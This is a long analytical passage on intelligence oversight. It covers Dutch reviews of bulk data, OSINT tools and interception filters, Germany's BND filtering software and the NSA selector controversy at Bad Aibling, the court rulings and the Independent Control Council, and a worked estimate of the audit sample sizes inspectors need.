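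These steps removed one reason for a high rating, the lack of a policy, but did not show that analyses had become lawful. The rating for article 50 is also hard to reconcile with the CTIVD's definitions, because it stayed at medium after unlawful analysis turned up in the second sample, and unlawful conduct in practice is one of the grounds for a high rating. The ratings therefore reflect the services' progress on their policies better than they reflect how often staff broke the rules.

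The CTIVD partly blamed the way the Act was introduced. The services had received no extra budget to implement it, and the legislature had made no transitional arrangements. The services had also concentrated on article 50 and turned to article 60 much later, although article 60 covers far more of their work.

### Tools that search hundreds of sources at once

The CTIVD next examined analysis software that the services had partly bought from commercial suppliers. Its *Automated OSINT* (2021) covers tools for open-source intelligence, which is drawn from information that anyone can obtain. An officer can enter a target's name and search hundreds of sources at once, including news sites, social media and commercial databases. The tool can then show how the results are connected.

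Some of these sources are very different from an ordinary web search. Suppliers combine leaked data about social media users into datasets that can contain billions of records. They also buy location data from brokers, who obtain it through advertisements in phone apps. If a passenger on the invented list used such an app, an officer might be able to track her phone beyond the airport without hacking or intercepting anything.

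The Act treats searches of open sources as a general power. The services need permission only if they collect data about a person systematically, meaning they can reasonably foresee getting a more or less complete picture of certain aspects of the person's private life. One search in a tool with hundreds of sources might produce such a picture, so an officer needs to know what the tool contains before deciding whether to request permission.

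The CTIVD asked whether the services understood the tools and their sources well enough to comply with the general rules on data processing, including those on proportionality and accuracy. The review covered July 2020 to March 2021. CTIVD staff interviewed employees from several teams, read internal policies and documents about the tools, and studied commercial products. They did not examine how officers used the tools in particular cases.

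The CTIVD had two reasons for this limit. Its preliminary inquiry showed that the services had paid little attention to the data rules when they acquired the tools, so later problems were likely. The services also did not always record searches under the general power when they produced no results. If an officer searched for someone ten times and found something twice, the records might show only two searches. The CTIVD therefore could not properly check whether staff should have requested permission for systematic collection.

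The CTIVD concluded that neither service understood the tools or the origin of the data well enough to comply with the Act. It recommended that they consider careful data processing when they select a tool, preferably under a joint policy. It also asked the legislature for a clearer legal basis, because the explanatory notes to the 2017 Act did not account for such tools and the intrusion was more serious than lawmakers had foreseen. In the meantime, it planned to develop temporary standards in consultation with the services, covering matters such as sources whose origin or accuracy the services could not establish.

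The data behind a tool can be a bulk dataset, but the CTIVD left that question out of this review. The question matters because a service may search a supplier's database without ever having its own copy, and a reviewer who looks only for large files on the service's systems would miss that database.

### What the 2026 review saw of analysis

The CTIVD's June 2026 review of bulk datasets was more favourable, but it covered a narrower kind of use. In the cases it examined, the datasets contained identifying data such as passport numbers, birth dates or postcodes, and officers searched them for specific details. The CTIVD considered this proportionate because officers do not examine all the data. It also found no sign that the services had used improper algorithms.

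That finding is weak evidence about pattern analysis. Looking up a passport number hardly requires an algorithm that could treat people unfairly, so a sample of look-ups is unlikely to contain one. The services do analyse patterns in other bulk data, for example to understand the nature and intentions of foreign shipping in the North Sea. The review also excluded intercepted data, and therefore everything that falls under article 50.

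The CTIVD describes the sample only as a select number of datasets. If a service used an improper algorithm on one in ten of its datasets, a random sample of ten would miss them all about a third of the time. The CTIVD chose its sample by risk, which could make detection more likely, but only if its criteria favoured datasets on which the services use complex analysis. The finding is good evidence about the datasets the CTIVD examined but weak evidence about the rest. The inquiry into AI and automated analysis that the CTIVD announced in 2025 is better suited to filling this gap.

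The case for analysing bulk data is stronger than the evidence on how the services do it. The CTIVD cites two examples from the committee that evaluated the Act in 2020. The AIVD used location metadata from a bulk dataset to identify Dutch people who had joined Islamic State, and the MIVD used bulk data to protect Dutch soldiers in Afghanistan. These examples show that the data can be valuable, but not how often an analysis is useful or how many people it wrongly identifies.

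### Tracing data into intelligence

The services could answer part of that question if they could trace which data supported which piece of intelligence, which is called data lineage. For example, if a report states that a man flew to Istanbul on 4 May, the service should be able to find out whether that fact came from the passenger list, an informant or a foreign partner.

The CTIVD found that the services could do this better. It recommended that they study the latest methods for automated tracing, which could show how much each dataset contributes and which facts in a report depend on bulk data. The services would learn which datasets are useful and have better evidence when they argue that they need to keep one. CSIS had such evidence for the foreign dataset that Canada's Intelligence Commissioner let it keep for ten more years.

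Tracing also helps the AIVD correct mistakes. If the agency discovers that a passenger list assigns some passport numbers to the wrong people, it needs to find every report that relied on those rows. Without a record of where the data was used, it can correct the list but may leave the error in an investigation file.

The CTIVD had already found in 2019 that staff could copy data to a hard drive or email it within and between the services, after which it could no longer be traced. The MIVD also sent data to the AIVD's network for further processing and kept the originals on its own system. If staff judged the data irrelevant and destroyed it on the AIVD's network, the MIVD's copy could remain until the end of its retention period. A year later the CTIVD reported that the MIVD still had not fully solved this problem.

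Better tracing increases the storage costs that concern the government. It also reduces privacy, because the services have to keep more records of whom they searched for and what they found. They could begin by tracing the facts that appear in finished reports, which are far fewer than all the results officers see and more likely to affect somebody.

### What the revision of the Act could change

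The Dutch cabinet is revising the 2017 Act and, according to the CTIVD, intends to change the rules for bulk datasets again. In its July 2026 reply, the government promised rules for supporting work and said it is considering rules based on intrusion. Both changes would affect automated analysis.

Supporting work includes using bulk data to improve models and applications. The CTIVD found that some departments did this work without applying the retention periods, the limits on unnecessary data or the access regimes. The services pointed out that only a small number of employees could see the data. The CTIVD accepted this as a reasonable safeguard in practice, but considered the practice unlawful because the law makes no exception for supporting work. It recommended that the new Act provide a legal basis if the services really need one, and set out the permitted purposes and safeguards. Under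 such an Act, the AIVD would have to show that it had a permitted purpose if it wanted to use the passenger list to improve a model that flags unusual journeys.

Rules based on how intrusive an analysis is could also end the odd difference between articles 50 and 60. The AIVD would need the same approval to identify somebody from a month of call records whether it had intercepted the records, hacked a phone company or bought them. The legislature would still have to decide how to treat simple searches. It could exempt a single look-up and require approval once an officer starts combining results about the same person, but the CTIVD could enforce that rule only if the services logged every search, including those that found nothing.

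## How the German foreign intelligence service filters intercepted communications

The Canadian and Dutch reviewers mostly examined data that a service had already stored, but Germany's BND also has to decide what it may store. When it taps a cable or satellite link to monitor foreigners abroad, the traffic includes communications of Germans and of people in Germany, which the BND may not collect under this power. People could not sort this much traffic, so the BND uses filter software called DAFIS.

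The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* gives a detailed public account of the process. Reporters Without Borders and seven individuals had challenged the BND's powers, and the court found the law unconstitutional. Parliament replaced it in 2021. The judges relied largely on what the government and the BND told them, so the account mainly shows how the system was supposed to work in early 2020.

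### From the cable to the analyst

| Step | What happens | Volume in the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Interception | The BND copies traffic with its own equipment or has telecommunications companies divert it | 17 orders from the Federal Chancellery, three of them for internet exchanges in Germany. The BND accesses about 10 per cent of the capacity they cover |
| Sorting by data type | Software discards data that is irrelevant for technical reasons, such as streamed video | Not given |
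| DAFIS | Software removes communications that involve Germans or people in Germany | Not given |
| Storing metadata | The BND keeps all the remaining metadata, normally for up to six months | Several orders of magnitude more than the stored content |
| Matching | Software compares the content with selectors | A six-digit number of selectors, which pick out about 270,000 communications a day |
| Deletion | The systems delete all content that matches no selector | Not given |
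| Review | Analysts judge whether a communication is relevant and whether they may use it | About 260 a day go on to other departments |

Suppose an engineer in Nairobi emails a supplier in Dubai, and the message crosses a cable that the BND taps. The software recognises the message as an email, and DAFIS finds no link to Germany. The BND therefore keeps the metadata. If the supplier's address is a selector, the BND also keeps the text for an analyst. If no selector matches, it deletes the text.

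About 90 per cent of the selectors are identifiers such as phone numbers and email addresses. The rest are words, which have to be very specific because a word like "bomb" would pick out too many irrelevant messages. According to the government, only about 5 per cent of selectors are used to gather information on particular people with the aim of taking measures against them. Foreign partner services supply 50 to 60 per cent of all selectors.

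Analysts pass on roughly one in a thousand of the communications that the selectors pick out. They are also supposed to find any Germans' communications that DAFIS missed, delete intimate conversations, and decide whether they may use communications of people in protected professions, such as lawyers.

The volume before filtering is less certain. *Bulk interception by Germany's BND and what the Constitutional Court said about it* (2020), a post on the blog Electrospaces, reports that DE-CIX, a large internet exchange in Frankfurt, told the court it handled an average of 47.5 trillion connections a day. DE-CIX said the BND could technically copy 1.2 trillion of them, or 2.5 per cent, while the judgment puts the BND's capacity there at 5 per cent. Both percentages describe what the equipment could copy, and DE-CIX does not know how much the BND actually takes.

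### How DAFIS recognises Germans

A phone call does not carry the caller's nationality, so DAFIS relies on formal signs. Kurt Graulich, a former federal judge, described how it works in a 2015 report for a parliamentary inquiry, and the Bundestag has published an open version. DAFIS has three stages:

1. It looks for obvious technical signs, such as the country code 49 or a German web domain like .de or .bayern.
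2. It consults the "Article 10 List", which contains phone numbers, email addresses and other identifiers that the BND knows to belong to Germans or people in Germany but that look foreign.
3. It checks a database of terms meant to protect "German interests", such as the names of certain companies.

The BND also uses IP addresses to work out which country internet traffic comes from. The invented cases below show what these signs can and cannot reveal.

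| Communication | Available sign | What DAFIS would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| A man in Hamburg phones Nairobi from his German number | Country code 49 | Remove it, correctly |
| A German nurse in Syria phones her mother in Hamburg from a Syrian number | The mother's country code | Remove it, correctly |
| The nurse phones a Syrian colleague | None, unless her number is on the list | Keep it, wrongly |
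| She emails the colleague from a .com address over a Syrian network | None, unless her address is on the list | Keep it, wrongly |
| A Syrian visiting Munich emails Damascus from a .com address over hotel wifi | A German IP address | Remove it, correctly |
| A Kenyan in Nairobi emails a friend there from a .de address | The .de domain | Remove it, although the rule does not protect him |

According to government documents described by Electrospaces, the BND can recognise a German calling from a Syrian number only by listening to the call. It then has to delete the recording and mark the selector accordingly. The nurse's calls would therefore be protected only after an analyst had listened to one of them.

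The list will not help most Germans abroad, because the BND adds their contact details only when it happens to learn them. Graulich found that no central unit searched for the numbers of Germans living abroad. The list does include the numbers of protected people the BND has monitored under individual orders, so DAFIS may recognise a German suspect more easily than a German nurse the BND has never heard of. The BND could improve the list by collecting contact details of Germans abroad, but it would then hold a large file on people it otherwise has no interest in.

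### How many Germans the filter misses

The government told the Federal Constitutional Court that the BND could match an IP address to the right country with 98 per cent certainty. Documents cited by the blog Electrospaces give a figure of 96 to 98 per cent. If the BND copied 1.2 trillion connections a day, an error rate of 2 to 4 per cent would assign 24 to 48 billion of them to the wrong country. (The blog's estimate of 2 to 4 billion seems to be an arithmetical slip.) Many of these errors would swap one foreign country for another and so would not affect Germans, and the BND's other checks would catch some of the rest. But even perfect matching would not protect the nurse, because her IP address is Syrian. The court recorded that nobody knew how many communications DAFIS wrongly classified as foreign.

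The government argued that the filters missed very few German communications in practice, because analysts discovered only about one a day among the 270,000 communications that the selectors picked out. This figure depends on how closely analysts look. At thirty seconds per communication, the BND would need about 280 people working eight-hour shifts every day to examine them all. Analysts probably don't give every communication even that much attention, so they may overlook many more German communications than they find.

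The figure also leaves out metadata. The BND stores all the metadata that passes DAFIS and analyses it mainly by computer. If DAFIS misses the nurse, records of her contacts can stay in the database for months even if none of her calls matches a selector. In that case, no analyst would have a reason to listen to a call and discover that she is German.

From 2004 to 2008, the BND tapped cables in Frankfurt with the US National Security Agency (NSA) in an operation called Eikonal. Electrospaces reports that the BND realised during the operation that it could not completely separate foreign from domestic communications.

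### Checking search terms and checking communications

Before starting a search, the BND must decide whether it may use a selector, and after intercepting traffic, it must decide whether it may keep a particular communication.

For example, the BND might be allowed to use the phone number of an arms dealer in Dubai as a selector. If the dealer calls a customer in Stuttgart, the selector is still lawful, but the call involves somebody in Germany. The BND can detect this only by checking the call itself. But if a partner service proposes the Stuttgart number as a selector, the BND can reject it before anyone searches for it.

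The BND developed the DAFIS filter to remove protected people from its own intercepts, and later applied it to the NSA's selectors too. It used the filter for both purposes at its station in Bad Aibling, as the Humanistische Union's *Datenverarbeitung des BND in Bad Aibling* also explains. In the process the court described, a separate quality assurance unit also checks whether selectors fit the BND's mandate and are lawful and plausible.

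Checking twice gives Germans limited extra protection, because both checks use the same signs and the same list. If the NSA had proposed the nurse's Syrian number, DAFIS would probably have accepted it as a selector and then kept her calls. The check on communications also searches their content for protected terms, so it might catch a call that mentions a German company, but not an ordinary conversation between colleagues.

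### The NSA's search terms at Bad Aibling

Under a 2002 agreement, the BND and the NSA jointly monitored satellite communications from Bad Aibling in Bavaria. They focused mainly on crisis regions and areas where German soldiers were deployed. The NSA supplied selectors, the BND searched the satellite traffic for them, and the system automatically sent the filtered results to the NSA. Most American staff left in 2012, but the BND continued the work.

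By 2013 the NSA had reportedly supplied about 690,000 phone numbers and 7.8 million internet identifiers. The number of people they concerned is unknown, partly because one email address can produce several selectors. In some internet traffic, for example, the "@" in an address appears as "%40", so the system has to search for both versions. Graulich found that the internet identifiers on the list he examined had produced an average of about eight selectors each.

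Until June 2008, BND staff checked the NSA's selectors partly by hand. They looked for the country code 49 and for German company names in the NSA's descriptions, and compared the selectors with the Article 10 List. In one comparison in September 2006, they found a single match among just under 100,000 phone numbers.

DAFIS took over on 16 June 2008. New selectors waited up to a week for an automatic check, and the BND rechecked the whole collection every quarter. An accepted number could therefore stay in use as a selector for up to about 100 days after the BND learned that it belonged to a German.

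These checks concentrated on Germans, but the agreement also set narrow limits on surveillance of European targets. In late 2005, BND employees noticed that the NSA had supplied phone numbers of the European aerospace companies EADS and Eurocopter. They removed 73 numbers in January 2006. Between late 2006 and early 2008, staff rejected another 401 phone numbers, including 102 that belonged to public bodies in EU countries and 130 to EU institutions.

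The BND nevertheless went on using the email addresses of European governments. In the summer of 2013, newspapers reported that the NSA had spied on EU missions. A BND manager whom the inquiry called D. B. had staff examine the internet selectors, and they compiled a list of about 2,000 email addresses, most belonging to European public bodies. In August, an employee at Bad Aibling searched for government addresses in EU countries, using terms such as "gov" and "diplo". He found about 12,000 selectors from 18 member states, none of them German. The head of the station told him to "delete" them, which meant marking them as rejected.

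### What the inquiry heard and what Graulich found

The selectors became a public controversy in 2015. In February, the parliamentary committee investigating the NSA asked the BND for evidence of American surveillance against German targets or interests, and the BND identified several lists of rejected selectors. The committee heard testimony from the head of Bad Aibling and D. B. on 7 May, according to the Bundestag's *Stenografisches Protokoll der 47. Sitzung* (2015). The inquiry's hearings also revealed that the third stage of DAFIS protected, among other things, German companies, foreign companies with German participation, and the names of German politicians.

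Members of the committee wanted to see the lists themselves. According to Will's *Zur Bedeutung des nationalen Schutzregimes für transnationale Kooperationen des BND*, the government refused and commissioned Graulich to examine them instead. On 5 November, the committee questioned him about his findings (Bundestag, *Stenografisches Protokoll der 69. Sitzung*, 2015).

The main list contained 39,082 selectors that the BND had rejected between 2005 and March 2015, some only after it had used them. Graulich sorted the selectors by the people and institutions they concerned. The table leaves out some smaller categories, and a selector can be counted in more than one category.

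| Whom the selectors concerned | Internet identifiers | Internet selectors | Phone selectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and companies in Germany, or with German identifiers | 192 | 4,971 | 54 |
| Germans in other EU countries | 5 | 57 | 19 |
| Germans elsewhere abroad | 355 | 3,269 | 354 |
| Public bodies in EU countries | 2,195 | 22,024 | 206 |
| EU institutions | 116 | 887 | 5 |
| Members of the German government or parliament | 0 | 0 | 0 |
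| Unknown | 371 | 4,593 | 2,132 |

The figure of 4,971 overstates the number of German targets, because the BND had labelled selectors as German when it could not tell whom they concerned. More than two thirds of the rejected selectors, excluding false matches, concerned public bodies in EU countries. Graulich concluded that nothing could justify surveillance of European governments on this scale, and that most of these selectors probably broke the agreement. He was more cautious about accusations of industrial espionage, because he could not tell from a selector why the NSA wanted the information. An aerospace company, for example, can be of military as well as commercial interest.

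Graulich's legal conclusion about German targets is harder to accept. He argued that the interception at Bad Aibling did not violate their rights in Germany because the system forwarded the communications without anyone there reading them. In his view, the violation happened in the United States, when NSA staff read the results. But the BND chose to run the system and send the results to the NSA, so it seems odd to place the whole violation abroad.

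### The BND's defence

The BND could reasonably blame the NSA for much of this. The NSA had agreed to the limits on European targets, and according to BND staff, American negotiators had proposed them. The NSA usually gave no reasons for its selectors. The BND also could not have known every foreign number that a German used.

Graulich adds that the station intercepted only satellite traffic. Most communications within Europe travel by cable, so a selector for a ministry in an EU country would pick up only messages that reached the ministry by satellite. This limits how much the NSA could have obtained, although communications between a European ministry and a crisis region could be among the most sensitive.

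The BND rejected only a few in every thousand selectors that the NSA supplied. This share does not show how many improper selectors the BND accepted, because Graulich examined only those it had rejected. He also relied heavily on the BND, working in its Berlin headquarters and having its technical department analyse the lists according to his criteria. He checked the analysis and changed some of its classifications, but he did not draw his own sample from the selectors still in use. Opposition members of the committee said it was a myth that the filters worked.

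The BND monitored allied countries on its own initiative as well as on behalf of the NSA, which also weakens its defence. In October 2015 a senior official and the BND's president told parliament's oversight panel, the PKGr, that the service had used its own selectors connected to EU and NATO countries. It had deactivated most of these selectors by then.

### Software, rules and missing checks

Graulich pointed out that DAFIS filters only what the BND has programmed it to filter. His complete confidence in its technical reliability was too generous, because his own report describes several errors it made. DAFIS rejected some phones' device numbers because they began with 49, like German phone numbers. It also rejected selectors whose descriptions contained the names of German cities, which the NSA had used as labels for targets unconnected with Germany. These mistakes deprived the NSA of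 some search terms but did not harm Germans' privacy.

Another technical weakness could have let German targets through. The NSA delivered related selectors in groups, and the BND split the groups up so that DAFIS could check each selector separately. If a group contained a German woman's .de address and her username on a messaging service, DAFIS could have rejected the address but accepted the username, because nothing in the username pointed to Germany.

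The filter let European government addresses through mainly because the BND had no official definition of "German interests" and its staff decided for themselves what the term covered. They did not extend the filter to European governments until 2013. Doing so earlier would not have been technically difficult, since an employee found thousands of the addresses by searching for a few obvious terms.

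Nobody checked the results well enough to notice the gap. The aerospace numbers in 2005 and the government phone numbers soon afterwards should have prompted the BND to look for similar email addresses, but it did so only after the press reports of 2013. Many employees did not know the text of the agreement with the NSA. They did not record why they rejected selectors, and the BND did not regularly discuss rejections with the NSA. The NSA apparently sent some of the aerospace numbers again after the BND had removed them.

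It is also generally impossible to find out what the improper selectors picked up. The BND told Graulich that it stored the results only temporarily and usually sent them only to the NSA. But his report also states that a copy went to the BND's own analysts. If so, the BND could have searched the results for European ministries while it still had them.

By 2020, according to the Federal Constitutional Court, BND staff were spot-checking about 300 selectors from partner services by hand each month, and 25 to 40 of the communications sent to each partner. But if one accepted selector in a thousand were improper, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them about three quarters of the time. A targeted search, like the one for government addresses in 2013, would be more likely to find them.

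## Checking filters and search terms from outside

In 2020, the BND's own staff checked its filters and its partners' search terms. On 19 May that year, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that people independent of the BND must also be able to examine both, along with the analysis of the intercepted data.

The court's main reason was that people under surveillance abroad can hardly defend themselves. If the BND reads the emails of an engineer in Nairobi, it does not have to tell him, so he would not know to sue. The BND can also start intercepting without any suspicion, as long as it has a purpose that the law allows. Oversight therefore has to take the place of the lawsuit he cannot bring and make sure that the BND sticks to its stated purpose.

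### What the court required

Under the judgment, the BND may copy German communications along with foreign ones if this is technically unavoidable. But before anyone examines the data manually, software must find communications between Germans or people in Germany and delete them without a trace. If parliament wants to apply the looser rules for purely foreign traffic, the software must also remove communications in which only one party is German or in Germany. The BND must keep developing its filters as the technology improves.

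The court accepted that filters miss things. If an analyst later notices that a caller is German, the BND must delete the call at once, unless the call reveals an immediate danger to somebody's life or to a similarly important interest. The BND had relied on its internal manual for such exceptions, but the court required parliament to write them into law.

Parliament also had to limit how much traffic the BND may collect and from which regions. The court refused to rely on the limits of the BND's equipment because technology changes quickly.

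For search terms, the court wanted the BND to divide its interception into separate measures, each with a stated aim, duration, type of danger and geographical focus. The BND had 17 broad orders at the time, but estimated that it pursued 100 to 200 separate intelligence interests. An outsider can judge whether a phone number in Dubai fits a measure on arms smuggling to Yemen, but an order that covers a whole region gives them little to check the number against. A court-like body has to approve in advance both each measure and the surveillance of people who may be dangerous or may face action by the authorities. Other search terms do not always have to appear in the application.

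The court was stricter about search terms from foreign partners, which had caused the scandal at Bad Aibling. A partner must explain why it wants to use a term. The BND must compare the terms and the results with lists of people who need protection, such as dissidents and whistle-blowers, and staff must check sufficiently large random samples by hand. The court considered these samples indispensable, at least until automatic checks improved on those of 2020. Inspectors must also be able to see this material. Because intelligence services normally may not show a partner's information to a third party without the partner's consent, the court wanted Germany to arrange its cooperation so that inspectors do not count as third parties.

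The court's requirements for automated analysis are less precise. Parliament had to set a basic framework, including rules on intrusive methods such as complex cross-checking of data, but could leave the details to the BND's manual if independent overseers could check it. The court left parliament a lot of discretion over algorithms, saying only that it "may" have to regulate them, in particular so that overseers can review them.

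### What the two arms of the Council can do

Parliament amended the BND Act in 2021. The new rules, which took effect at the start of 2022, forbid the BND to use strategic interception to collect personal data of German citizens, German companies and people in Germany. The BND must filter out such data automatically as far as is technically possible, keep its filters up to date, and delete any data they catch. It must also log deletions and mark the data it keeps with the purpose and means of collection, so a reviewer who finds an email in an analyst's file should be able to tell why it is there.

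The Act limits the BND to 30 per cent of the transmission capacity of the world's telecommunications networks. This limit formally meets the court's demand, but it is so high that the BND is unlikely ever to reach it.

The same law created the Independent Control Council, with one arm that works like a court and another that works like an inspectorate.

| | Judicial arm | Administrative arm |
|---|---|---|
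| Who works there | Six experienced federal judges, in panels of three | Inspectors and technical staff |
| What it can approve | Interception measures, hacking of foreigners' systems abroad, and certain especially sensitive surveillance | Nothing |
| What it can inspect | Mainly the BND's applications and reasons | How the BND collects and processes data afterwards, including its filters and search terms |
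| What it can stop | A measure, which lapses if the judges find it unlawful | Nothing directly. It can object, and the judges decide if the BND and the Chancellery do not give way |

Suppose the judges approve a measure against arms smugglers for a year. Six months later DAFIS, the BND's filter, starts letting through calls that Germans make with a new kind of internet phone number. The judges would not notice, because they saw only the application. An inspector from the administrative arm could find the fault by examining the filter. But if the BND disagreed, the inspector would have to go through the objection procedure, during which the faulty filter might stay in use.

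Dividing the work this way makes sense because judges are good at weighing reasons, while engineers are better at finding out why a filter fails. It also follows the judgment closely. The court asked for an administrative body that can examine any part of the process at random and on its own initiative, and wrote that a right to object was enough.

### What is known about the Council's work

The Council published its rules of procedure in the federal gazette, and in 2023 some of its members published their own draft of a new law on the Council. According to *Bedingt kontrollfähig* (Wetzling, 2024), no German authority had done anything like this before. The Council also reports to parliament's oversight panel, the Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium, whose public report includes a section on the Council.

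The public cannot learn from rules of procedure how often the judges refuse a measure or what inspectors find when they test a filter. Wetzling, a researcher at a Berlin think tank, complains that the Council also reveals too little about how it interprets the BND's powers. Canada's Intelligence Commissioner publishes his reasons with the secret parts removed, and the CTIVD publishes its findings, so the need for secrecy does not fully explain why so little is known about the Council.

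The Council's powers have also led to a dispute between the BND and the federal data protection commissioner. In December 2023 and January 2024, the commissioner asked to see the orders for hacking operations whose results the BND held in a large file. The BND refused, in part by arguing that only the Council may check whether such orders are lawful. That position is consistent with the division of responsibilities. However, without the orders, the commissioner can see what the file contains but cannot tell whether the BND was allowed to collect it.

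### Where critics see gaps

The think tank interface, where Wetzling works, credited the 2021 law with progress on the legal framework, the protection of rights, and the approval process, but saw missed opportunities in all three areas.

Wetzling's main concern about technical surveillance is metadata. The Act has a detailed approval procedure for collecting the content of communications but much weaker rules for metadata, although the European Court of Human Rights considers metadata equally worthy of protection. He cites Elisabeth Steiner, an inspector at the Council, who found that the Act does not specify which intelligence interests the BND may pursue with stored metadata, or by what means. She doubted that rules this open would satisfy the court. Her criticism carries extra weight because the Council has to apply these rules.

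For example, the judges might approve intercepting a cable to look for arms smugglers. The BND could then analyse the stored metadata to map a trade delegation's contacts without further approval from the judges. Dutch law requires separate approval for some analyses of intercepted metadata.

The government can answer that the Constitutional Court let parliament leave the details of analysis to the BND's manual, and that the administrative arm can inspect an analysis afterwards. An approval stage would also create a lot of paperwork, as the Dutch services found. But inspectors need a standard to judge an analysis by. If the law contains little about permitted methods, they may find a very intrusive analysis and have no clear rule to cite in an objection.

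The administrative arm's mandate is another weak point. The Act lists the judicial arm's powers in some detail but describes the inspectors' work much more vaguely. Vague wording can help inspectors if everyone reads it broadly, as the court's judgment suggests they should, but it becomes a problem when the BND disputes whether something is within their remit. Parliament could have listed what inspectors may examine, such as log files, metadata labels, and the tests in which the BND samples a cable to see whether it is worth tapping. Wetzling also considers the objection procedure too complicated and slow.

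He also argues that the judges do not examine applications closely enough. They cannot realistically review every search term, since the BND had a six-digit number of them in 2020. At a minute each, 200,000 terms would take one person about 20 months, and the BND constantly changes its terms. Independent testing therefore depends on inspectors who draw good samples and judges who ask questions that the BND has not already answered in its application.

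For the second problem, Wetzling proposes an advocate within the Council to represent the people under surveillance. Richard Mosley of the Canadian Federal Court similarly appointed an independent lawyer to assist with the first Canadian datasets. An advocate could ask why the BND needs a particular cable or whether a narrower measure would be enough. Wetzling also wants inspectors to be able to check the BND's systems in real time, which would help them find a faulty filter before it has run for months.

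### The 2024 decision and the 2026 reform

On 8 October 2024 the Constitutional Court ruled on another power, which lets the BND intercept communications between Germany and other countries to detect cyberattacks. It accepted the purpose but found the rules partly unconstitutional. The law did not properly require the BND to remove purely domestic communications, gave too little protection to the intimate conversations of foreigners abroad, and let the BND destroy its deletion records too early. The court also found the G10 Commission's oversight inadequate. It allowed the rules to stay in force until 31 December 2026 at the latest.

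Deletion records matter a great deal to an inspector. If the BND tells her that it deleted a German's email in March, but the record of the deletion is gone by June, she cannot tell whether or when it did so, or whether anyone read the email first.

The government used the deadline to propose a much larger reform. According to Großwald's *Berlin's Cabinet Adopts the Intelligence Reform Giving BND and BfV Active Measures*, the bill the cabinet adopted on 12 August 2026 contained the first separate statute for the Council. It also required the Council's approval before the BND disables the infrastructure of state-affiliated hackers. Reporter ohne Grenzen (2026), the German section of Reporters Without Borders, complained that it had ten days to comment on a 707-page draft.

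In the first debate, on 24 September, Nina Warken, the minister responsible for the BND, said that the reform strengthened oversight by transferring it to the Council, and that parliamentary oversight would also become stronger. Clara Bünger of the Left Party said that oversight would get worse (Hausding 2026, *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*). The transfer meets part of Wetzling's criticism, because he had wanted the Council to oversee more of the services' work, but it does not by itself create an approval stage for analysis. Schantz found that the July draft gave the Council no control over analysis with AI.

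The Bundestag passed an amended version on 13 November, with only the governing parties voting in favour. The AfD, the Left Party and two Greens voted against it, and 69 Greens abstained. Shortly before the vote, the governing parties had added further powers for the BfV. *An welchen Stellen Union und SPD die Geheimdienstreform ausbauen* (Leisegang and Biselli, 2026) reports that under these plans the BND could still monitor journalists.

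The reform would make the quality of the filters more important. According to *Germany's Emerging Intelligence Governance Paradigm* (2026), the cabinet's bill would let the BND briefly keep intercepted data for "cold-start" analysis, so that it could look back at earlier traffic. Previously, if DAFIS failed to filter out a German's email, the BND would still have discarded it unless it matched a search term. Under the bill, the BND could keep the email for up to six months, and an analyst might find it with a term that nobody had thought of when it was sent.

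### How large a sample an inspector needs

The Constitutional Court asked for sufficiently large samples but did not specify a size. A hypothetical audit helps to estimate one. In this example, the BND intercepts one million communications, of which 50,000 are protected because they involve a German or someone in Germany. The filter removes 99 per cent of the protected communications and nothing else. This leaves 500 protected communications among 950,500, or about one in 1,900.

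An inspector draws 1,000 of these at random. The chance that none of them is protected is about 0.99947 to the power of 1,000, or 59 per cent. So she would probably find nothing wrong, even though the filter had missed 500 protected communications. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, she would have to check about 5,700. At two minutes each, this would take 190 hours and involve reading thousands of private messages from people whom nobody suspects of anything.

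The calculation assumes that she can draw from everything that passed the filter, that each communication is equally likely to be selected, and that she recognises every protected communication she sees. The last assumption is the least realistic, because an email from a German abroad may contain nothing that reveals the sender's nationality.

| What the inspector checks | Number checked | Chance of finding at least one protected communication |
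|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 1,000 | 41% |
| Random sample | 5,700 | 95% |
| Random sample, if she recognises only half of the protected communications | 5,700 | 78% |
| Sample from one risky stream of 20,000, with 400 of the 500 missed communications | 150 | 95% |

The last row assumes that most mistakes come from one source, such as a new satellite link on which the filter works badly. An inspector who knows where to look can then find a mistake with a much smaller sample. This is a good reason to tell inspectors about every change to the BND's sources and filters. But they should still take some random samples, since otherwise they would find only the kinds of mistakes they already expect.

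A sample with no errors is also not enough to show how often the filter fails. If the inspector checks 5,700 communications and finds no protected ones, she can be fairly confident that the filter missed no more than about 500. Missing 500 would be an error rate of 1 per cent if there were 50,000 protected communications in total, but 50 per cent if there were 1,000. To calculate the rate, she needs to know how many protected communications the filter removed, so the BND would have to keep a count even though it deletes the communications.

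She could also test the filter with messages whose senders she knows. If it removes all of 300 randomly chosen test messages, she can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than about 1 per cent of messages of that kind. This takes far less work and intrudes on nobody's privacy. But the result depends on which messages she uses, since DAFIS would score very well on messages from Germans with German phone numbers and .de addresses and very badly on messages from Germans who use Syrian numbers.

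The BND's monthly spot checks in 2020 were small by this standard. Staff checked at most 40 of the communications sent to a partner each month. If one in 1,900 of the communications sent were protected, staff checking 40 a month would find one about every four years.

### What the Dutch committee found in the interception filters

The Dutch services also filter the traffic they intercept in bulk, but they do so to pick out data that may be relevant to an investigation. DAFIS instead removes the communications of people the BND may not monitor. A mistake in a Dutch filter can therefore affect people of any nationality whose communications the services have no reason to keep.

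The CTIVD's *Filteren uit een ongerichte stroom gegevens* (2026), report 85, covers the filter framework, the broadest of these filters. The CTIVD reviewed the framework in the first half of 2026 because the services had begun to intercept more traffic under the Temporary Act. It first looked in the services' systems, then interviewed staff and asked further questions. It examined how particular filters worked and how the services controlled them, but did not publish an error rate or the number of filters it examined.

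The services use three kinds of filter:

- The filter framework keeps data that fits a broad description, for example because one of the devices is linked to an investigation into a certain country.
- Leads are narrower, such as a type of malware that a target often uses.
- Selectors are known details of people under investigation, such as a phone number.

Only designated staff may examine the data that passes the framework and the leads, mainly to find new leads and selectors. Investigators normally receive only data that matches a selector. This separation limits the harm from a broad filter, because an irrelevant message can be stored without any investigator being able to read it.

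The CTIVD found that the services apply each of the three filters (the framework, the leads and the selectors) directly to the intercepted stream as well as in sequence. The explanatory documents to the law give the impression that data has to pass all three in that order. If the services intercept a cable for an investigation into one country, for example, the framework may reject a message that has nothing to do with that country, but a selector can still keep it if it contains a phone number from an unrelated terrorism investigation. Each investigation needs its own permission, and the CTIVD considers the practice lawful, but it doubts that the legislature foresaw it. The practice also makes the framework a weaker safeguard than a reader of the law might think.

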